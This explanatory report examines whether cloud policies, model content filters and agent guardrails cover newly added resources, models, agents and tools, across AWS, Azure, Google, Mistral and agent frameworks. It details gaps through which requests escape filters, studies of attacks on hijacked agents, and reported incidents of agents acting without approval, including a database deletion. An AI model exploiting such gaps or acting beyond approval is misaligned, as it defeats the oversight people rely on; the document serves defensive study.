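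The third effect, deploy-if-not-exists, adds something missing, such as encryption on a new database. Microsoft specifies that the check runs after Azure has created the resource, by default ten minutes later, and customers can set a delay of up to six hours. If an administrator used this effect to switch on logging, each new resource would have no log for a short period. The policy doesn't change resources that existed before it until somebody starts a remediation task.

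Deny and deploy-if-not-exists policies protect new resources better than existing ones. If an organisation turns on a policy today and tests it by creating a database, the policy will work, but older databases will stay as they were. Azure re-evaluates all resources once a day, so the older databases will still appear in the compliance report.

Azure offers the same choice as AWS for new resource types. One built-in policy permits only the types on a list, so it blocks new types. Another forbids only the types on a list, so it allows new ones.

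Rules about a resource's settings are harder to extend to new resource types. Microsoft's *Azure Policy definition structure basics* explains that a rule reads a property through an alias, a name the engine recognises for that property, so a rule can't inspect a setting that has no alias. If a rule contains an invalid alias, the engine treats the whole policy as not applicable. A misspelling is therefore easy to miss and can leave a policy that applies to nothing, much like the misspelled name in a Multics access list.

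Omitting one line from a policy can also reduce its coverage. In Azure, a policy's mode determines whether it evaluates all resource types or only those that support tags and locations. If the mode is omitted, Azure PowerShell sets it to "all", but the Azure command-line tool leaves it empty, which limits the policy to the narrower set. The same policy text can therefore have different coverage depending on which tool is used to submit it.

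AI models have been a special case. In early 2025, Microsoft's support for policies on Azure Machine Learning deployments was still in preview. It reported on new and updated deployments and kept each record for 24 hours. It did not report on models deployed before the policy, so an administrator who used the report as an inventory would have missed them.

### Google Cloud's overrides and starting rules

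Google Cloud arranges resources in projects, projects in folders, and folders in an organisation. Its Organization Policy is a set of constraints, each limiting one kind of behaviour, such as creating long-lived keys for a program's account. A new project inherits the constraints set on the folders and organisation above it. Some constraints are either on or off, and others list permitted or forbidden values. For lists, the administrator chooses whether a project's policy adds to the inherited one or replaces it.

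Google's switches, unlike Azure's denials, can be overridden by a project's own setting, so a project can turn off a switch that the organisation turned on. Native, a cloud security company, warns that administrators who expect Azure to work the same way will misjudge which rules it enforces. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because somebody used to Azure might turn on a Google constraint for the whole organisation and assume that no project can be exempt. Only administrators who hold the policy role can override the constraint, because ordinary project owners lack the permission.

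A new constraint usually leaves existing resources unchanged. For example, a constraint that forbids external addresses on virtual machines does not remove addresses already in use. A new Google service is subject only to the constraints that Google has written to include it. The constraint that restricts which services a project may use also works only for services that Google supports.

Since 2024 Google has also turned on a set of security constraints in every newly created organisation. Among other things, they block the creation of service account keys and restrict which domains' users can receive access. An older organisation, such as one created in 2020, has to turn them on itself. AWS is trying something similar with a limited number of customers. *Managed policies for your organization* describes SCPs and RCPs that AWS writes and users can't change. One of the rules stops users from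 leaving the organisation, since they could otherwise avoid all the other rules by leaving.

### Kubernetes admission control

A Kubernetes cluster runs programs in units called pods, and teams keep their pods in separate namespaces. Requests to create or change an object go to the cluster's API server. The server checks who is asking and whether they have permission, then runs admission control, a last set of checks before it stores the object.

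Pod Security Admission is built into the server. A label on each namespace selects one of three levels: privileged, which restricts nothing; baseline, which blocks known ways for a pod to take over its host machine; and restricted, which is stricter still. If there is no label, the server uses a cluster-wide default, which is privileged unless an administrator has changed it in the server's configuration file. That file can also exempt named users, namespaces and types of runtime, but customers who rent a managed cluster often can't edit it.

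An admission webhook is a separate program that the server calls for each matching request. Its configuration sets which types of object it checks and, through a selector, which namespaces. An empty selector matches all namespaces. If the webhook doesn't respond, the server either refuses the request (`Fail`, the usual default) or lets it through (`Ignore`), depending on the failure policy.

A webhook's rules can use wildcards for object types, so it can receive requests about a type created after the webhook was installed. But its checks may not suit that type. A check that looks for forbidden settings in a pod will find none in an object with a completely different structure. Azure's own policies for Kubernetes don't permit the wildcard. According to Microsoft's documentation, they cover all namespaces except excluded ones by default, but the policy's author must name each kind of object.

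Both forms act only on requests, so pods that are already running when someone adds a rule keep running, although Pod Security Admission warns about existing pods when someone tightens a namespace's level. Pods that a machine starts directly from a file on its own disk bypass both forms because they don't need the API server's approval.

### A new namespace with no label

Suppose Bramley Freight moves its agents to a Kubernetes cluster. The security team wants to prevent any agent from running in a privileged container, which would give the agent nearly complete control of the host machine. A developer creates a namespace called `invoices`, adds no labels, and, following a tutorial, submits a pod configured to run in privileged mode.

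The server identifies the developer and confirms that the developer may create pods in `invoices`. The request then reaches admission control. What happens next depends on which of these arrangements Bramley has:

1. *Pod Security Admission with the original default.* The server finds no label and applies the privileged level. The pod starts, and nobody receives a warning.
2. *Pod Security Admission with a cluster-wide default of baseline.* The server finds no label, applies baseline and refuses the pod.
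3. *A webhook that selects namespaces labelled `checks=on`.* The selector doesn't match, so the server never consults the webhook. The pod starts. A failure policy of `Fail` makes no difference, because a webhook that the server doesn't call can't fail to answer.
4. *A webhook that selects every namespace except those labelled `checks=off`.* The server consults the webhook, which refuses the pod. If the webhook is down, `Fail` still refuses the pod, along with every other pod that the webhook would have checked, and `Ignore` lets it start.
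5. *Azure Policy's Kubernetes rules, with no list of namespaces.* The rule covers `invoices` because nobody has excluded it. It names pods as the kind to check, so with a deny effect it refuses this one.

The third and fourth arrangements can use the same webhook program with the same rules about pods. They differ only in the selector, which determines whether those rules apply to a namespace that nobody has labelled.

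Under Arrangement 2, a developer's command can appear to succeed even though no agent runs. Developers usually submit a Deployment, a template from which Kubernetes makes pods, and the enforcing mode of Pod Security Admission checks the pods but not the template. The server would therefore accept the Deployment and then refuse each pod made from it. The developer will notice the missing agent but may take a while to find out why. Setting a warning level as well as an enforcing one helps, because warnings do apply to the template.

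The second and fourth arrangements also depend on who can edit labels. A developer who can label `invoices` as privileged, or as `checks=off`, can create an exception without approval. Bramley would need to allow only the security team to set those labels.

### Known classes and new classes

The table compares the engines, with AWS's two main policy types in separate rows because they treat new services so differently.

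| Engine | New account, subscription, project or namespace | New class of service or resource | Objects that already exist | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS service control policies | Inherits from the root at once, and from a unit after somebody moves it there | Allowed under a deny list, refused under an allow list | The engine checks their next request | Management account, service-linked roles |
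| AWS resource control policies | Same as above | Uncovered until AWS supports the service and the customer names it | The engine checks the next request to use them | Management account, service-linked roles |
| Azure Policy | Inherits from the group it lands in | Allowed or refused by type; rules on settings need an alias | Marked non-compliant, and some need a remediation task | Excluded scopes, exemptions |
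| Google Cloud Organization Policy | Inherits, unless an administrator overrides | Uncovered until a constraint includes it | Usually keep their state | Overridden projects |
| Kubernetes admission control | Depends on the cluster default or the webhook's selector | Covered if the webhook's rules use wildcards | Pods keep running | Exempt users and namespaces, pods started from local files |

It is not accurate to say that inheritance covers new members of known classes, or that new classes stay outside it until the provider adds support.

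The first half holds in the three cloud engines when the new member is created below the point where the rule is attached. Otherwise somebody has to move it there. AWS's warning about the root and Microsoft's report of what customers do both suggest that many organisations attach their strictest rules lower in the hierarchy. The first half fails for Kubernetes in its original configuration, where an unlabelled namespace gets no restrictions even though namespaces are as familiar as any class in the system.

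The second half describes RCPs, declarative policies and Google's constraints well, but it is wrong about allow lists. An AWS allow list or an Azure list of permitted resource types applies to a new service on the day it launches, without anyone adding support for it, because the rule needs only the service's name. For a rule about who may read a resource or how it is configured, the provider first has to build more detailed support for the new service into the engine.

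New accounts and resources inherit the policies of the part of the organization they are placed in. Customers can often block a new type of service from the day it launches, but they can't set detailed limits on its use until the provider supports them. A company that wants to try a new AI service under tight limits may therefore have to block it for some months or use it without some of those limits.

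## Whether content filters reach newly released models

A cloud policy engine usually treats a new database like earlier ones, but a new AI model can have different safety settings from its predecessor because its supplier may choose different defaults for each generation. A customer who upgrades can therefore lose a filter without changing any safety setting.

### Changing defaults in the Gemini API

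Other companies' programs can use Gemini, Google's family of large language models, through an interface called the Gemini API. Google's adjustable filters rate prompts and answers in several categories of harm, such as harassment and hate speech. Each rating estimates how likely the text is to be unsafe, from negligible to high, and a threshold determines which ratings lead to a block. The "Block some" threshold, for example, stops text rated medium or high. *Safety settings*, Google's guide to these filters, warns that text can get a low rating even if the harm it might do is serious, because the ratings don't measure severity.

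Google has twice changed the default content filter setting, which applies when a developer sets no threshold. In mid-2024, the default was "Block some" for every category. By late 2025, it was "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for the others, with separate defaults for a category about elections. In 2026, the default is "Off" for Gemini 2.5 and all later models.

"Block none" and "Off" both let everything through, but Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, explains that only "Block none" still returns the filter's ratings, which an app can use to apply its own rules. The filter therefore still covers a model set to "Block none", but not one set to "Off".

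Suppose a developer at Bramley Freight built a customer chatbot on Gemini 1.5 Flash in mid-2024 and never set a threshold. If the chatbot drafted a reply to a customer that had a medium probability of being harassment, Google blocked it. If the developer changed only the model name to Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2026, the same reply would reach the customer. The developer would see no error message, because a request without thresholds is valid. If Bramley's code logged Google's ratings, the log would stop getting new entries.

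A developer who set thresholds in 2024 would keep them when switching to a newer model, because they are sent with each request. However, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that Google ties each adjustable filter to a model version and may alter the filter for a future model, so the same threshold may block different texts after an upgrade. Google has also added a category for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety filters. A developer who set all four categories in 2024 has no threshold for jailbreaks, and unset categories are off on current models.

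Google's documentation has made the change easy to miss. One paragraph of the late-2025 guide gave the new default, but another still described blocking at medium probability and above as the default. Google Cloud's guide gives "Off" as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but the instructions for a sample request on the same page label the medium threshold "default". A developer who read the wrong line could easily believe that a filter covered the new model, and Bramley would then be using the model without that filter.

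Google attributes the current default to "the model's inherent safety" and recommends adjusting the filters only if an application consistently needs it. Google also keeps a second layer of filters that developers can't modify or disable. This layer covers all prompts and responses on every Gemini model and protects against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Other fixed filters block answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as national ID numbers. New models have these protections from the day of release, and customers don't need to turn them on.

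Bramley's chatbot would therefore keep its protection against the worst material but lose the separate check for insults, sexual content and milder dangerous advice. How much this matters depends on how often the newer model produces such text, both unprompted and when users ask for it. Google warns that Gemini models can still generate harmful responses, especially when explicitly prompted to. Leaving the filters off is easier to defend for an internal tool that summarises delivery notes than for a chatbot open to the public.

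### Guardrails on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock hosts models from many developers, and each customer can build guardrails from parts such as content filters, banned topics and filters for sensitive information. In the simplest arrangement, an application names a guardrail in each request, so coverage is opt-in and depends more on the application than on the model. If Bramley's code always names the guardrail, changing models needn't affect coverage, but a new program runs without a guardrail if its developer forgets to name one.

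AWS first gave administrators a way to catch requests that lack a guardrail. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition for identity policies, the rules that grant permissions to users and programs. Bedrock rejects any request that doesn't include the guardrail the policy requires. Developers still have to add the guardrail themselves, but if they forget, they now get an error instead of unfiltered answers.

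Since April 2026, Bedrock has been able to add the guardrail without the developer's help. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) describes a new type of policy that works across an organisation. Setting it up takes three main steps:

1. An administrator creates a guardrail in the management account, saves it as a numbered version and gives member accounts permission to use it.
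2. The administrator writes a Bedrock policy that names this version and attaches it to the root, an organisational unit or a single account.
3. Accounts below that point inherit the policy, as they do other AWS policies, and Bedrock applies the guardrail to their model calls.

An account can also enforce its own guardrail, and an application can specify another. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), a guide from the preview period, explains that Bedrock then applies both along with the company's guardrail, and uses the most restrictive setting where they overlap. A team can therefore add checks to the company's guardrail but can't loosen it.

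AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* requires a separate guardrail for each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) where a customer wants enforcement. If a new model launches first in a region that the customer's policy doesn't cover, a team that tries it there will do so without the guardrail. The customer could prevent this by using a service control policy (SCP) to block regions it doesn't use.

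The policy also names a fixed version of the guardrail. If the security team saves an improved version 2, the policy keeps applying version 1 until somebody edits it. Enforcement excludes automated reasoning checks, which ordinary guardrails can include. A wrong guardrail address can stop every model call in the affected accounts.

Callers can also mark parts of a request for the guardrail to inspect. By default, Bedrock ignores these marks and scans everything, but the administrator can change this. If the administrator chooses the selective setting for user messages, an application could mark one harmless sentence and leave the rest unscanned. The preview guide recommended ignoring the marks for this reason, but its sample policy applied them, so anyone who copied the sample got the weaker setting.

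Even full coverage leaves some harmful content unfiltered. AWS's own figure is that Guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images.

### Include lists and exclude lists

A Bedrock policy can apply a guardrail to all models or only some. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policy syntax and examples* describes two lists, one of models to include and one of models to exclude. The guardrail applies to every model if the policy has neither list, or if the include list is empty or contains "ALL". A model that appears on both lists is excluded.

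A guardrail that includes "ALL" models covers new ones by default, while one that includes only named models is opt-in. An administrator who tests both policies when writing them may find no difference, because both can apply to the same existing models.

An empty include list applies the guardrail to every model on Bedrock. Suppose Bramley's list names one model, and the firm stops using it. An administrator who deletes that name, expecting to switch the guardrail off, would instead extend it to every model. This errs on the side of more filtering, but it's the opposite of how an allowlist of tools works, where an empty list permits nothing.

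Enforcing a guardrail on every model causes problems with models that guardrails don't support, chiefly embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a program can search it by meaning. According to the preview guide, a call to such a model under an enforced guardrail returns an error, which is probably why AWS's sample policy includes "ALL" and then excludes two embedding models. If AWS released another embedding model, calls to it would fail under that policy until somebody added it to the exclude list.

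Both kinds of list therefore need upkeep, but Saltzer's point about unnoticed mistakes favours the exclude list. A developer whose search tool returns errors will quickly ask for an exclusion, but a chat model missing from an include list answers as usual, so the missing filter can go unnoticed.

### Automatic access to new models on Bedrock

The choice of list has mattered more since AWS changed how customers get new models. Administrators used to switch on each model separately on a Model Access page. Since 15 October 2025, AWS has enabled serverless models automatically in all commercial regions (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). Customers can call these models without running any machines of their own. Anthropic's models still require a one-time form about intended use, but an organisation can submit a single form for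 all its accounts.

Users still need permission to call Bedrock, but administrators no longer have to switch on each model first. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* tells administrators who relied on the old model access page to use identity policies and service control policies (SCPs) instead. Models that those policies already blocked remain blocked.

AWS also retired the permission that had let people switch models on, so rules that mention it no longer have any effect. If an organisation had kept new models out by denying that permission to everyone except its security team, its rule would still appear to be in force, but staff with ordinary Bedrock permissions could call the new models.

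AWS gives two examples of a replacement SCP. One denies all models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but AWS considers such block lists impractical because administrators would have to keep adding new models. The other denies every model except Amazon's own Nova family, so it has the effect of an allow list.

Two months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) announced models from seven developers in one day, including Google, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. None were DeepSeek or Nova models, so the first SCP would have allowed all 18 and the second would have blocked them all.

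Even the second rule admits some new models, because its wildcard, `amazon.nova*`, permits any future model whose identifier begins with `amazon.nova`. To approve models one by one, an administrator has to write each full identifier, including the version. Bramley might reasonably accept the wildcard if it trusts Amazon to keep the family's behaviour consistent, but the Gemini example shows that defaults can differ between models in the same family.

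An organisation now has to choose both which models people may call and which models its guardrail covers. The table shows what happens when Bedrock adds a chat model that neither policy names, assuming staff have ordinary permission to use Bedrock.

| | Guardrail covers all models except named ones | Guardrail covers named models only |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may call any model not on a block list | The model runs with the guardrail | The model runs without the guardrail |
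| Staff may call only models on an allow list | Bedrock refuses the call. After approval, the model runs with the guardrail | Bedrock refuses the call. After approval, the model runs without the guardrail until somebody adds it to the second list |

The bottom right cell is easy to overlook because a company with two lists of approved models appears cautious. The person who approves a model for use may not know that the guardrail has a separate list. A company could avoid this gap and still strictly control access by having the guardrail cover all models.

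### A Bedrock endpoint without guardrails

Programs send requests to Bedrock through one of two addresses, called endpoints. The older one, `bedrock-runtime`, supports Guardrails, but the newer one, `bedrock-mantle`, does not.

In June 2026, AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommended the newer endpoint for new applications, although its table marked Guardrails as unsupported there. That month, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches a redesigned console optimized for OpenAI- and Anthropic-compatible APIs* (2026) announced a console designed around the same endpoint. By August, AWS instead recommended `bedrock-runtime`, noting that it supports Guardrails. Programs already using the newer endpoint don't have to move.

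Some models, and ready-made tools such as web search, are available only through `bedrock-mantle`, so a team that wants one of those models can't simply follow the new recommendation. AWS says its enforcement policies apply to all model calls on Bedrock, but its testing instructions use only call types that `bedrock-mantle` doesn't accept. The endpoint guide doesn't specify whether calls through `bedrock-mantle` fail or run unfiltered when a guardrail is enforced.

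If requests sent through the `bedrock-mantle` endpoint run unfiltered, they bypass even a policy covering "ALL" models. An administrator can check by sending the endpoint a prompt that the guardrail should block. Until someone has run that test, it's safer to assume that a model available only on that endpoint has no guardrail.

### Default filters on Azure

Microsoft sells access to models through Foundry, its Azure platform for building AI applications. A customer must deploy a model to use it, and Microsoft assigns each deployment a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2 unless the customer chooses another. A customer who never opens the safety settings therefore gets a filter on a new model in Foundry, but only the built-in protections on a current Gemini model.

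Microsoft's default filter for OpenAI text models blocks hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or above, in both prompts and answers. It also checks prompts for jailbreak attempts and answers for protected text and code. The checks vary by model type, and image generators, for example, get extra ones for deceptive pictures of political candidates and for depictions of public figures. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four content categories in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so the filter still applies when a model answers in Polish but may protect less well.

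Customers can adjust the thresholds, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Microsoft has restricted applications for full control to "managed customers" and said that nobody could become one at the time. An ordinary developer therefore can't remove the filter from a new deployment.

The default has two limits. Microsoft doesn't apply the guardrail system to audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. It also says the system covers models "sold by Azure", so the system may not cover models that other companies sell through the same catalogue.

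Microsoft applies its standard guardrail to new model deployments automatically, but a company's own stricter settings are opt-in. Suppose Bramley creates a guardrail that blocks insults at low severity and attaches it to the deployment behind its chatbot. If a developer later deploys a newer model without selecting that guardrail, Microsoft assigns the standard one, which has a medium threshold. The new model is still filtered, but less strictly than the security team intended.

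An administrator who trusted the labels in Microsoft's overview would choose the weakest filter while trying to choose the strongest. The overview labels the "Low" setting "least restrictive" and the "High" setting "most restrictive", but it describes "Low" as flagging content of low severity and above and "High" as flagging only the most severe.

Microsoft suggests checking that the default filter is active by sending a prompt that should trigger it. The same check would work on other platforms after a change of model. The Gemini developer could have used it to find out quickly that the old filter no longer applied, provided the test prompt fell into an adjustable category rather than one that Google always blocks.

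### Filters only on request at Mistral

The French company Mistral leaves its guardrails off unless the developer turns them on. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, a developer can list guardrails in each request or attach them to an agent when creating it, in which case every conversation with that agent inherits them. A request to a new Mistral model gets no moderation check if the developer has done neither.

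A program that includes a guardrail can keep it when the model changes. Mistral's checks run on a separate moderation model, and the request names the guardrail and the chat model in different fields, so developers can change the chat model without changing the guardrail. Developers who set Gemini thresholds explicitly can also keep them, but Google may alter the underlying filter with each model version.

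Mistral's guardrails inspect only the input, before it reaches the model, so they can't catch a new model that responds to an innocent question with abuse. That is one of the main things a company might worry about after an upgrade. To check answers, a developer has to send them to Mistral's moderation service separately and write code to act on the scores. Developers can also choose to block requests when moderation itself fails, by setting `block_on_error` to true.

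Mistral's *Safe Prompt* describes an earlier setting, also opt-in and now deprecated, that placed a short instruction before the user's message asking the model to avoid harmful or prejudiced content. With the setting on, Mistral's models declined every question in a set of hostile test questions. But it worked only if the model followed the instruction, so a good result on one model was weak evidence about the next. The newer guardrails avoid this weakness because the moderation model can block a request before it reaches the chat model.

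Other providers use a similar arrangement. According to Oracle's *Guardrails for OCI Generative AI*, Oracle applies no guardrails to its ready-to-use models by default, although those models include some basic output filtering.

The table compares the four main platforms when a customer starts using a new text model and changes no safety settings.

| Platform | What a new model gets | Who must act to add more | What customers can't switch off |
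|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Built-in protections, with the adjustable filters off | The developer, who sets a threshold for each category | Protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons |
| Amazon Bedrock | The organisation's or account's guardrail if an enforcement rule covers the model, or any guardrail the application names | The developer of each application, or an administrator for each region | Member accounts can't change the organisation's enforced guardrail, but its administrators can |
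| Azure (models sold by Azure) | Microsoft's default guardrail | Nobody for the default, and the customer for a stricter guardrail | The default content filters, unless Microsoft has approved the customer |
| Mistral | No guardrail | The developer, in each request or when creating an agent | None of the guardrails, since all are optional |

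## Whether guardrails reach new agents and tools, in documentation and experiments

Agents call models, call tools and pass work to one another, so the designers of an agent framework have to decide where each check runs. Their documentation usually explains this, sometimes in a short passage on limitations. A developer who misses that passage can add an agent or a tool that no check covers.

### Guardrail boundaries in OpenAI's Agents SDK

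OpenAI's Agents SDK is a software kit for building agents that can hand a conversation to one another. Developers can attach guardrails to the user's request, to the final answer or to a tool call. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* sets out where each one runs:

- An input guardrail runs only if its agent comes first in the chain.
- An output guardrail runs only if its agent writes the final answer.
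- A tool guardrail runs only on the function tools to which a developer has attached it.

Suppose Bramley Freight now handles customers' messages with three agents. A reception agent reads the message, a tracking agent looks up the parcel, and a reply agent writes the answer. The reception agent has an input guardrail that blocks abusive messages. The `lookup_parcel` tool has a guardrail that checks whether the parcel belongs to the customer. The reply agent has an output guardrail that removes other people's addresses. When a customer asks where a parcel is, all three guardrails run.

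The firm then adds a refund agent with a new tool, `issue_refund`. Reception passes refund requests to this agent, which replies directly to the customer to save time.

| Guardrail | Parcel enquiry, before and after the change | Refund request, after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Input, on reception | Runs | Runs |
| Tool, on `lookup_parcel` | Runs | Runs if the refund agent looks up the parcel, but doesn't check `issue_refund` |
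| Output, on the reply agent | Runs | Doesn't run, because the refund agent writes the answer |

The firm can now pay out money without a check on the payment, and send an answer without a check for addresses, even though nobody removed a guardrail. Parcel enquiries still get all three checks, and any tests that Bramley wrote for the original workflow would still pass.

Copying the existing guardrails onto the refund agent would only partly fix this. The output guardrail would run because the refund agent writes the final answer, but the input guardrail would not, because reception still comes first. A developer reading the refund agent's definition would see an input guardrail that has no effect on this route. If Bramley later had the reply agent polish refund answers, the reply agent's output guardrail would run instead of the refund agent's. Coverage therefore depends on the order of the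 agents as well as on which ones have guardrails.

OpenAI advises developers to put guardrails next to the tools that cause side effects. A guardrail on `issue_refund` would check refunds whichever agent requested them. Similarly, if a developer marks a tool as needing approval, the run pauses before the tool executes, even if the call comes after a handoff or from a nested agent. A check on a tool therefore covers agents that developers add later, but each new tool still needs its own check.

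An input guardrail can finish before the first agent starts, or run alongside it to save time. If they run together, the agent may already have done some work when the guardrail stops the run, so OpenAI recommends letting the guardrail finish first for risky or expensive tasks.

A company can also lose a control by moving from a finished product to software it builds itself. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions. Applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit Auto-review, so a team that relies on it in Codex must build its own review step when it writes an agent.

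### The GitHub Copilot firewall

GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a coding agent called Copilot. A firewall limits the agent's internet access by default, but a recommended allowlist lets it download common software packages. If the agent runs a command that tries to contact an unlisted host, the firewall blocks the request. GitHub then adds a warning to the proposed code change, showing the address and the command, so developers will quickly notice a mistaken block.

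The firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the agent's machine. If a team connects an MCP server for searching error reports, the server can contact hosts that aren't on the firewall's allowlist, even though the settings page still shows the firewall as enabled.

GitHub discloses these exclusions and warns customers not to treat the firewall as a comprehensive security solution, since sophisticated attacks may bypass it. An earlier GitHub guide, written when the product was called Copilot coding agent, listed the same exclusions.

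An organisation's owners can force the firewall on or off for every repository (a project's store of code). Unless they do, each repository's administrators can turn it off. By default, those administrators can also add hosts to the allowlist. GitHub keeps separate settings for the coding agent and Copilot code review, so an owner who tightens the rules for one must also change the other's settings to cover both.

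### Plugins and callbacks in Google's Agent Development Kit

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers apply the same check narrowly or broadly. A callback is a function that runs at a chosen moment, such as just before a tool call, and developers typically configure it on one agent or tool. A plugin is a set of callbacks that developers register once, on the runner that executes the agents, and it applies to every agent, tool and model call the runner manages. The ADK reference page *Class BasePlugin* draws the same distinction.

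If Bramley had built its workflow with ADK and put the address check in a plugin, the check would have covered the refund agent from its first run. A callback on the reply agent would have missed that agent. But the plugin covers only the runner it is registered on, so if another team started a second application with its own runner, someone would have to register the plugin there too. The plugin also wouldn't cover the invoice agent on the finance analyst's laptop, which doesn't use ADK.

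In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) regard checks inside an agent's own process as the most common approach and structurally the weakest. The team that writes the agent can also change the check, often in the same release and under the same deadline. Their company, Aurite AI, instead runs a separate service that must approve an agent's actions before the agent takes them. The service blocks any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so the operator can see what to define next.

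Oswal and Cadeddu's design covers new actions by default, but only for agents that contact the service. They acknowledge that a system governing only known agents covers "the compliant subset". They have written software that scans code to find other agents, but their running system doesn't use it yet. They also admit that a component meant to verify records verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The design is running in a few private pilots, and their paper doesn't measure how well it works.

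### Default stances in 21 production systems

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, using public sources such as documentation and engineering blogs. It found that 16 let people limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, and 14 let people write policies for it.

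They also compared default stances, meaning what each system lets an agent do before anyone configures it. This is the access default, so the survey doesn't show whether a control would reach a new tool. Their examples include:

- *Open:* Aider, a coding agent, has no sandbox, the confined environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach.
- *Partial:* Cursor edits files automatically but asks before running shell commands.
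- *Closed:* Codex starts in a restricted mode, as does Google's Gemini CLI.
- *Tiered:* OpenClaw denies actions at the level of the agent but allows tools inside its sandbox.

Wang and colleagues claim that every public incident in their corpus came from a default-open system, but they don't list the incidents or say how many there were. The only one they identify is Replit Agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025, and Replit is missing from their table of system defaults. They say Aider also has "associated incidents" but don't describe any.

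The paper also doesn't give the number of users, or hours of use, under each stance. If most people used default-open agents, most incidents would involve them even if the default made no difference.

Wang and colleagues classify Copilot CLI's "YOLO mode", which skips all approvals, and Cursor's Auto-Run as default-open, although users have to choose these modes. The paper lists Copilot CLI's ordinary settings as closed and Cursor's as partial. If an agent deleted files after someone switched on YOLO mode, the incident would count as evidence against open defaults, even though Copilot CLI's default is closed.

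Open defaults may well be more dangerous, and Saltzer's argument gives a reason to expect it. But this survey can't be used to estimate how much more.

### Approval fatigue and permission drift

Many agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Wang and colleagues say that asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login system can trigger dozens of prompts. They compare this to browser security warnings, which they say people click through more than 90% of the time. The study they cite for that figure is about alarms in security operations centres, so it is weak evidence about browsers and even weaker evidence about agents. The problem is familiar, though, and the products offer several ways to reduce the number of prompts.

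The most common way to exempt an action from approval is an "always allow" button, which approves the same action in future. The earlier count of unguarded additions assumed that people exempt a fixed 2% of them. With "always allow", people keep adding exceptions long after they install a tool, so the exempt share rises with use.

Few products help users narrow permissions again after they have widened. Wang and colleagues name only Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, although their appendix adds that users can edit Claude Code's settings. They found no production system that shows users how far permissions have widened during a session. An approval control can therefore cover nearly everything at first and gradually cover much less, without anyone deciding to weaken it.

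A sandbox can reduce permission prompts without anyone adding exceptions one by one, because the agent acts freely inside it and asks only before crossing its boundary. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The remaining prompts are more likely to deserve attention, but only if the boundary is sensible.

A second review, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), looked at whether people can change permissions they have given. Between April and June 2026, it examined 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from research papers, and then tested five commercial agents. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, two of them only between sessions.

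The commercial agents were generally better at this, but testing them revealed gaps that would be hard to find in documentation. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval before every action that a permission policy covered. Its agent mode controls a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for it. The agent could open Gmail in that browser without the approval it would otherwise have needed. The approval control did not cover this new way of doing the same thing, much as a control might not cover a new tool.

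Michael and Roesner also found that Claude did not always ask for approval under its "Needs approval" setting. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's technical log marked the call as not requiring approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, gave users no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder, and old sessions kept that access when reopened.

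Codex's Auto-review was easier to understand. It was off by default, and once a user switched it on, it applied to every tool in the session. Users could not exempt one tool or review only the most dangerous ones. The tests took place in May and June 2026, and these products change often. Because the software is closed, Michael and Roesner could only infer how the controls worked from what the agents did.

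### Sapien's test of policies on hijacked agents

The experiments described here fix which agents and tools a control covers, then change the control. They show how much a control can achieve once it covers everything, but none compares default coverage with opt-in. An experiment could do so by giving similar teams the same guardrail, applying it automatically for some and requiring enrolment for the others, then counting the unguarded agents and tools after a few months.

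Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, tested a policy engine that uses a language model to write a new policy for each task. The model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not emails or web pages that an attacker could have altered. An enforcement point then checks every tool call against the policy.

A user might ask an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. An allowlist can permit the tools for listing transactions and sending money, but it doesn't limit who gets paid. Sapien's policies are stateful, so they take account of what the agent has already done and read. Such a policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list.

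The experiment used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks with more than 600 tools. The researchers wrote 212 attacks, most of which misuse tools that the task requires. They assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent but that every call still went through the enforcement point. For each attack, they checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

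| Policy | Attacks blocked on Toolathlon (212) | Attacks blocked on AgentDojo (949) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Allowlist of tools | 32.4% | 82.7–86.8% |
| Sapien's stateful policy | 64.6% | 93.2–95.2% |

The zeros follow from the assumption that the attacker controls the agent, since only the agent could stop the attack. The ranges for AgentDojo, a benchmark of shorter tasks, cover four models, while the Toolathlon figures come from one model.

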